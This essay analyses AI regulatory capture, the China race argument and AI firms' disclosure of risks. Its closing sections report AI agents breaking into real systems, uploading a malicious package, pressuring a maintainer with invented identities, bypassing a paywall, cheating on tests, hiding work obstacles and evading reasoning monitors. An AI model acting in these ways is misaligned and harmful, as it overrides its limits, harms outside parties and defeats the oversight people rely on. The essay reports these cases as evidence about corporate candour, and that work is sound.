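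Anthropic's record is more mixed than either Sacks or Amodei suggests. Gizmodo says the company opposed SB 1047, and Amodei says it was "ambivalent". In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to drop a proposed agency and to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. A company that wanted a strict regulator to keep out competitors would not have asked them to drop the agency. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

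The case against Anthropic grew stronger in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that the company had supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois because nobody yet knew which stricter rules would work. He now wanted outside experts to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

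That is close to the licence in Stigler's textbook case. A threshold based on computing power is also less favourable to newcomers than one based on revenue, because a new company can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it sells anything. Amodei says the tests would be stricter for the most capable models than for less capable ones, which could help companies that are catching up, depending on who set the threshold and how often they raised it.

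Anthropic might care more about the costs that rules impose on companies its own size. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and several large competitors already followed. A former congressional staffer described this motive to Wei and colleagues: a company that has already paid for safety measures can ask the government to require them, so that its competitors have to match it while it need not spend more. This would benefit Anthropic, but it could also benefit the public, because a careless company could no longer gain an advantage by skipping safety tests.

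The government could also use the power to block releases against the company that asked for it. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in the same month as Amodei's proposal, citing national security concerns. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls those concerns "undefined". Amodei's plan limits the government's power to four specified risks and calls for safeguards against political favouritism.

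### Money in politics

Most of the political money has gone to the opponents of regulation. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on candidates who favour lighter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour safety rules, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The ratio of about six to one is only a rough guide because it compares a spending plan with a single donation. Meta also set up its own super PACs, with tens of millions of dollars, to oppose strict state laws.

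Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. The law applies mainly to the largest developers. If it protected them from competition by start-ups, Brockman would be spending money to defeat a legislator whose law helped his company.

Anthropic's donation makes it hard to argue that the company's support for regulation is just talk. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure, because a company that expected to profit from safety rules would also pay for candidates who supported them. Anthropic also spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the quarter before.

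### How companies weaken rules

Few of the specialists Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about Stigler's version of capture. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people in government, universities and non-profits, excluding anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Competition between companies came up in only three interviews. In one of these, the expert said AI developers were not yet trying to protect themselves through regulation because they had not managed to make money from their products. That reason no longer applies, given Anthropic's revenue since then.

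People at advocacy groups may be quicker to notice rules that are too weak than rules that are too strong, so the sample could lean towards that answer. But most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Wei and colleagues asked which methods of influence mattered. The most common answer, in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Companies argue that regulation would mean losing the race with China, that safety and innovation are opposites, or that lawmakers should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying models. They also publish voluntary safety policies, which can become the starting point for official rules. These policies may be useful, but they let the companies choose what counts as adequate.

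Direct lobbying came second, with 13 interviews. In 2023 companies and their associations hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington. Trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI, and their statements can make one large member's position look like the whole industry's view. Ten interviews covered the funding of academic research. One former staffer said that companies don't need to change anybody's mind if they can support researchers who already agree with them. Holman and Bruner simulated this selection process.

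Companies also know things that officials do not. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who recognise their ignorance turn for help to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. The former staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know far more about them. Experts mentioned in nine interviews that companies withhold information, for example about the data used to train a model.

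Small companies can use these methods too. The French start-up Mistral hired Cédric O, a former government minister, as an adviser, and he lobbied for the European Union's AI law to include an exemption that would have covered Mistral. Size thresholds can therefore result from lobbying, and a high enough threshold exempts companies whose models are dangerous.

Birhane and colleagues reached a similar view from their 100 news articles, in which they counted 249 instances of methods that can lead to capture. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and ways of avoiding existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. They warn that their count does not measure how much capture there is. News articles also cover conflict more readily than quiet cooperation. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), even though it argues against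 a central AI regulator, accepts that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers against competitors.

### Who would gain from a slower pace?

The proposal that best fits the charge of self-protection came in 2026. That July, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing development was necessary. He said that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

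He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they improved their models. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Karpf suggests that Amodei would delay the sale if he were worried enough. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent at a company that could offer them much better-paid jobs. He notes that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the evaluators, have legal authority.

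Whether a slower pace would benefit Anthropic depends on whom the limit applies to. Imagine a scale on which the leading company's model scores 100 and a challenger's scores 94, with both gaining one point a month. The challenger is six months behind. (These numbers are invented.)

If a limit cuts both companies to half a point a month, the challenger stays six points behind while the limit lasts. This doubles the leader's advantage in time, because the challenger now needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's current level. If the limit applies only to the leader, the challenger gains half a point on it each month and catches up after a year, when both score 106.

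In August, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic's preferred version of the plan would slow the very best models without restricting companies that were catching up, which would hurt the leaders' business and help challengers. In September he wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These statements contradict each other if he meant an advantage over challengers, but he may have meant one over companies outside the agreement, such as Chinese ones.

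The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when anyone in a country develops AI above a certain level of ability. Under this kind of pacing, challengers could advance freely until they reached that level, and the leaders would lose much of their advantage while they waited there. A limit on each company's rate of progress, which is closer to what Amodei proposed in September, would protect the leaders' advantage.

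Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Trent (2026), who calls the proposal a moat in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Hassabis agreed too. Karpf's argument does not easily explain their support, since they had no reason to help Anthropic beat them. Their support would make sense if a slower race benefited all the leading companies by letting them spend less on each new model without fear of falling behind. It would also make sense if the Hugging Face attack had frightened all of them. Competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down could be breaking competition law, which is presumably why Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

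Amodei returned to the subject in November with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that his strategy of improving the industry by example works better for the company in the lead, though being ahead also speeds up everybody else. Both a sincere believer in that strategy and a shareholder would want Anthropic to stay ahead. We could learn more from the wording of an actual bill than from either motive, especially from whether it restricted companies that were behind.

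### What proof of capture would take

In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal commission that regulated the railroad. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would eventually adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof that railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

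They set a higher standard for claims of regulatory capture. Someone who alleges capture should first explain what policy would serve the public, specifically enough that evidence could contradict the explanation. They should then show that the actual policy moved away from this and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because almost any rule benefits somebody.

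Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, where industry influence makes a rule less useful but the rule still does more good than harm. Sacks's argument against an AI regulator holds only if the capture is strong. If Anthropic had only shaped a disclosure law to suit itself, the sensible response would be to improve the law.

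Sacks's case against Anthropic over SB 53 does not meet this standard. The company did act, by endorsing the law and proposing an early version of the exemption. But the exemption helps smaller competitors, and Sacks has not shown that Californians are harmed by being able to read large AI companies' safety protocols. The 2026 proposals could favour Anthropic more, especially a limit on every company's speed, but a proposal that no legislature has passed is evidence only of what a company wants.

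For the same reason, OpenAI's 2023 request for licences did not lead to regulatory capture. Sacks's charge hardly fits Google and Meta, because they opposed the rules that were supposed to protect them. Musk supported SB 1047 when xAI was a year old and behind its competitors, so he had little to gain from a barrier to entry.

The broader definition of capture, which includes rules that companies have weakened, fits OpenAI, Google and Meta better. They sought to override state laws, and the evidence of their intent is public. But that attempt failed too, when the Senate rejected the ten-year ban 99 to 1. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws, which Sacks championed, is a stronger possible case of capture. To prove it, critics would still have to show that the companies' lobbying helped to produce the order and that the state laws it targeted were good for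 the public.

Europe may be a case of weak capture. Companies helped draft the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI law, and Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts became weaker until protections for human rights were optional.

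## Is the claimed threat from Chinese AI a closer parallel?

Officials who believed the Air Force's warnings about Soviet missiles had a reason to fund the Air Force, but officials who believe an AI company's warnings about the kind of product it makes have a reason to test, delay or forbid that product.

A foreign rival puts an AI company in the Air Force's position. If China might soon overtake the United States, the government has a reason to buy more American AI, help build data centres and remove rules that slow the companies down. A rival also changes how people may respond to warnings about the technology itself. Someone who hears that advanced AI could be catastrophic may want to stop it, but if they also hear that China will build it anyway, they may want America to build it first.

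### What the companies asked for

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI policy and, according to the House Science Committee (2026), received more than 10,000. Just Security found that the submissions it surveyed shared the themes of energy and infrastructure, a federal override of state AI laws, and export controls.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Anthropic (2025) expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners, as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the United States to widen its lead before then. The table shows some of each company's requests from March 2025.

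| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI developers | Relief from state laws on advanced models for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government | More federal capacity to test models, and compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks |
| Chip exports | Strict controls on China, but no caps on computing power for friendly countries | A ban on selling China the H20 chip, and stronger measures against smuggling |
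| Electricity and construction | Tax credits, loans and a "national security waiver" from environmental review | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and faster permits |
| Government purchases | Quicker approval of AI tools, and funding for custom national security models | AI help wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video |

OpenAI would have wanted most of this even if China had no AI industry. Cheaper power, government contracts and fewer state laws help any AI company. So does the freedom to train models on copyrighted work, which Lehane also requested. He wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The requests may still be sensible, but we can learn little from them about how seriously OpenAI took the threat. People with no AI to sell shared the general concern. Cole McFaul, an analyst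 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told GZERO Media (2025) that keeping America's lead was a national security imperative.

Anthropic's requests fit the Air Force pattern less neatly. Tighter chip controls suited its business because they would hold back Chinese competitors, while chip makers such as Nvidia would lose the sales. Axios (2025) reported that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark were about to press for stronger controls in meetings with congressional committees, including the House committee on China. But Anthropic also used a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, to argue that the government should be able to test any powerful model, "foreign or domestic". The China argument can therefore support rules for American companies as well as relief from them. It can also support opposite requests, since Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some models, while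 the AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, asked the government to help American companies compete by leaving open models unrestricted.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the AI Race". Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the faster permits, wider federal use of AI and support for safety testing, and noted that many of the recommendations matched the company's own. Anthropic still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. The plan thus gave AI companies much of what they had asked for on construction and government purchasing, but did not include transparency standards that they would have had to follow.

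In a second submission that October, Lehane (2025) warned of an "electron gap". China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, and the United States had added 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, supported by loans, lighter environmental review and tax credits for data centres. The name recalls the missile gap, but these figures did not depend on guesses about hidden installations. They are weak evidence of a gap in AI, though, because the Chinese figure covers power for homes and factories as well as data centres.

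In both submissions, OpenAI accepted that the United States was ahead. In March Lehane rated R1 as at best equal to several American models, but wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The Air Force's argument became much weaker once satellite photographs showed that the Soviets were behind. OpenAI's argument depends only on China catching up, so finding that China is three months or even a year behind would not refute it.

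The China argument does not always outweigh fear of the technology. Amodei's company made the case against China in 2025, but a year later he called for a slower pace, and Ted Cruz, who had long supported beating China, called for guardrails. The Air Force never faced this choice, because Soviet missiles gave it no reason to ask for fewer of its own.

### Racing an opponent who isn't running

Scientists who feared nuclear weapons helped to create them because they thought an enemy would otherwise do so first. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, tells this story as a warning to people who worry about AI. The physicist Leo Szilárd conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start work on a bomb, fearing that Germany would build one. Hitler decided against a bomb programme in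 June 1942, partly because his advisers thought it would take three or four years, but the American project went on. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign after learning, in late 1944, that there was no German bomb to deter. Officials threatened him with deportation if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

Belfield's second case is Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s convinced that a Soviet surprise attack might be close. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect it. The 1961 finding that the Soviets had only four long-range missiles showed that the premise of his work was false. The secret estimates that the Air Force gave RAND had misled him. Ellsberg later said he would gladly have worked at RAND without pay, so personal gain doesn't easily explain his error.

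Belfield thinks people who fear AI could make the same mistake. They might believe in an "AGI gap", meaning that an opponent was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities. They might then support a crash programme to get there first. If that programme took 0.4% of national income, as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, it would have cost about $84 billion a year when Belfield wrote. If the opponent was not racing, the programme would mainly bring forward the danger they wanted to avoid.

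Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One pointed out that Belfield drew his lessons from two cases that suited them, although the United States had also made the opposite mistake when it expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Another asked what would have happened if the scientists' fears had been correct, since even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb might have justified the project. Belfield agreed that the scientists were probably right to start, given what they knew, but said he was telling a cautionary tale, not claiming that most races are mistaken. His examples are better evidence of how hard a race is to stop, since the United States did not slow its missile programme when it learned that the gap was imaginary.

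Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, has described a similar danger in the rivalry with China. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, Shanahan (2023) told senators that leaders in both countries were convinced the other side was rapidly building military AI. He said exaggerated claims were feeding "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation" that could push both to deploy unsafe systems. He rejected the idea that America had lost the race, because the Chinese military had as much trouble as the Pentagon using AI widely. He wanted intelligence agencies to keep comparing American AI with that of China and Russia, and he wanted the governments to talk to each other.

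Shanahan's doubts are somewhat credible because they undercut a good argument for funding the kind of work he used to lead. Yet in the same testimony he asked for substantially more money for military AI and said the country could not risk slowing down. He was still challenging the "AI arms race" story in *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank where he is a fellow. A guest of the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez also disputes that there is an arms race in spending, since AI takes only about 1% of the US defence budget, and prefers to call the rivalry an "adoption competition".

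### Does the race lower safety standards?

A race can lead officials to accept weapons that fail more often, as well as bring the companies money. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this is happening with military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power, took the Soviet threat seriously but thought that experts should only measure a risk, leaving the public and its institutions to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, with a far lower target for designers. Engineers turn such limits into permitted failure rates. A safety system may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed at the least demanding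 of four standard levels, and no more than 0.01% at the most demanding. The builder then writes a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for one particular use.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and safety organisations have kept this vocabulary but dropped the numbers. They test whether a model has dangerous abilities in general, but a commander needs to know how often it will pick the wrong target. They apply the term "safety case" to claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", for example, without defining a catastrophe or an acceptable probability of one. Military buyers may then assume that the model meets the older standards. Khlaaf and Myers West think officials accept this because of the combined claims that AI may threaten humanity's existence and that China must not get ahead. This could weaken American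 forces against China, since unreliable models make mistakes and give enemies new ways to attack. They quote the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

They argue convincingly that a model's score on general puzzles cannot show how it will perform in a particular weapon system, however capable models become. Their evidence that fear of extinction helped to lower the standards is weaker. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", but he was using the race as a reason to worry less about AI's dangers. Anthropic, one of the companies they criticise, was also willing to fall out with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons.

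Khlaaf and Myers West also make the Cold War look more careful than it was. Starr proposed his limits for nuclear power stations rather than weapons. Strategic Air Command, which had the bombs, resisted coded locks, and the Air Force delayed safety refits. Fear of a rival weakened safety standards then too, so military AI resembles the Air Force's case more than their contrast suggests.

### What outsiders can check

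In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Christian Ruhl warned that software is harder to verify than traditional weapons. They cited the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has. Khrushchev used much the same deception with Soviet missiles.

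Chinese companies have since made this kind of bluff much harder by releasing many of their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, spoke of a "three-month gap" in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Thousands of people would try a Chinese model once it was released, so an error as large as those in the 1960 missile forecasts could not last long.

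Other researchers have access to R1 and can repeat Anthropic's tests of it, so readers need not trust the company about the results. Anthropic reported that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious, which helped the company's case for government testing. It also reported that R1 had no abilities that directly threatened national security, which made China look less dangerous.

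A released model shows only the minimum its developer can do. A Chinese company could withhold a stronger model from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and a secret military project might publish nothing.

Chips are harder to check than released models. Clark (2025), answering written questions from Congress, relied on DeepSeek's own report that it had trained the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800 chips, and inferred that it had probably bought them before the American export controls of October 2023. Smuggling also makes the total number of chips uncertain. Anthropic complained in its submission that buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 advanced H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review. Even an exact count would not show whether the owner was using the chips to train military or commercial systems.

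Intentions are the hardest to check, and the Air Force's highest missile forecasts depended on them. Lehane's claim about 2030 has some public basis, since the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by then. But a government can want a leading industry without running a crash programme to build AGI first. Belfield suggests watching for signs of such a programme: top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large computing centres with no known purpose, and unexplained government spending.

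Some advocates of faster military AI no longer base their case on a gap between models. Estes argues that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whichever side deploys them faster and connects them better to its command systems. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for accelerating the military's use of AI. Estes may well be right, but outsiders cannot see the military systems his argument depends on, whereas anyone can download the models. The comparisons Shanahan proposed would cover how the Chinese military uses AI, but intelligence agencies would presumably have to make them in secret, as they did the missile estimates.

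## Do AI companies understate the dangers of their own systems?

Anyone can download an open Chinese model and test it, but few people outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can examine those companies' strongest unreleased models. The public learns about such models mainly from what the companies publish, and some of those statements harm the companies' interests more than others.

When a chief executive warns that AI might one day escape human control, the warning applies equally to every competitor, nobody can check it soon, and the company can keep selling its products. A finding that the company's newest model helps people make weapons concerns that one product, and it can delay the release, force the company to add safeguards, or help someone who sues the company. A company can therefore warn sincerely about AI in general and still want to reassure people about its own model, much as Strategic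 Air Command warned of Soviet missiles while resisting locks on its own bombs.

How much incentive AI companies have to reassure people depends on the danger and the audience. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Rapid AI-assisted research therefore appeals to shareholders, but it also leaves people less time to find and fix problems in each new model.

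### The August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects improvement in its models' abilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's own work rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

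In a Risk Report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

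METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its private central estimate but left out the uncertainty around that estimate. This mildly understated the danger, though Anthropic itself gave METR the document that revealed the omission.

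METR also studied the acceleration directly, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees between 12 August and 29 October and examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

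Readers cannot check this judgement properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving its models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

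METR published the alarming conclusion, but the redactions left the public unable to tell whether the evidence supported a more or less alarming one. METR itself found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's statements changed within days. Early in November, it wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card (test report) for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

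Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Still, Anthropic put the reassuring statement in the document about its product, and the alarming one in a document that shareholders can sue over if it omits a risk. METR had published its findings five days earlier, which may also have hastened the admission.

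Anthropic's August wording could turn out to be more accurate than METR's. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR credited AI with too much of the acceleration. Research needs labour to think of ideas and computing power to test them, and in the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. If AI doubled the labour alone, progress would be about 1.46 times as fast. But a company with more ideas to test would also buy more computing power for experiments, and doubling that too would make progress twice as fast. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the added computing power is counted. If so, Anthropic was right to say that AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

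METR found clearer faults in Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) considered the survey too small and its answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research.

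### The promise to pause

A finding of danger hurts a company most when the company has promised to act on it. Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The Center for AI Safety cited the decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

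Kaplan's argument may be right, but he could just as well have made it in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company had less revenue to lose then, and a pause was further off. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company also changed its threshold for AI-automated research between its February and August reports. Such a revision can correct a badly drawn threshold or let a company avoid an inconvenient finding, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence will struggle to tell which has happened.

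Weaker promises may, however, have made Anthropic more candid. A company that must stop when it crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. Once Anthropic could admit to a danger without having to pause alone, it had less reason to avoid doing so, which may help to explain why it admitted to one a week or so after first warning investors. The public learned more about the danger but had a weaker assurance that the company would act on it.

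### Late, missing and leaked documents

Other companies have published less about safety testing than Anthropic, or published later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a document on its safety tests about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not one of the most advanced models. xAI released Grok 4 that July, the day after an outcry over posts in which Grok had praised Hitler, and published no safety report until August.

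OpenAI has let outside organisations test some of its models before release since GPT-4, but this access is of limited use if testers don't have enough time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint that it had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models. METR still found that o3 tended to cheat on tests. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

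Late reports are weak evidence of concealment, because a company in a hurry may not have finished the paperwork. So these cases do not show that the companies knew of a danger and hid it. They are better evidence that the companies were willing to delay reporting.

The evidence against Meta is more direct. Its internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and the public found out only because somebody leaked the guidelines to Reuters in August 2025. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

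Disclosure has since improved, partly because SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a report on each major new model. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a trial assessment of whether AI agents could operate inside the companies without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR does not list xAI among the companies it has worked with on such assessments, so outsiders have less basis for judging whether xAI understates its risks.

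### Admissions, and who would have found out

Anthropic first disclosed its models' break-ins between 30 July and 9 September 2026, well before it described them in its prospectus. Its account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four cases. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions, but concluded that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

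The victims had their own records and the malicious package was public, so outsiders might have discovered some of the break-ins, though not necessarily who was responsible. SB 53's rule on reporting serious incidents to California did not oblige Anthropic to publish a detailed account. Anthropic's judgement of its models was the most voluntary part of the account, because the company could have blamed the faulty set-up alone and few outsiders could have contradicted it.

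Other admissions deserve less credit. Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, so a government body already knew. Bot Mutiny also lists an incident in which Claude got round a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, which Anthropic confirmed in an Axios story. OpenAI could hardly have hidden its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the company. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN and *The Indian Express*, but the companies affected could have noticed the intrusions themselves.

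In its August report, Anthropic admitted to a problem that outsiders were much less likely to have discovered. For eleven months there had been a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to stop people from using its models to make known chemical and biological weapons. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had missed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its assessment of that risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

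OpenAI has published unflattering results as well. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle to their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's system card added that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

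Disclosing how well the model evaded OpenAI's monitors is stronger evidence of candour than disclosing the missing files, because users would eventually have noticed the files but could not have measured the evasion. However, the disclosure about evasion did not stop the release, and OpenAI could present it beside better results.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested some of each other's models. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than Claude in Anthropic's tests, so Anthropic was publishing a result that favoured a competitor.

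### What evaluators may publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It had promised this in September, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

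The terms vary, even for METR's work at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older, stricter agreement.

| Arrangement | What evaluators could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing |
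| METR's study of acceleration, August–October 2026 | Internal data and staff, but METR did not try the unreleased models | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Information within each assessor's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

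Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

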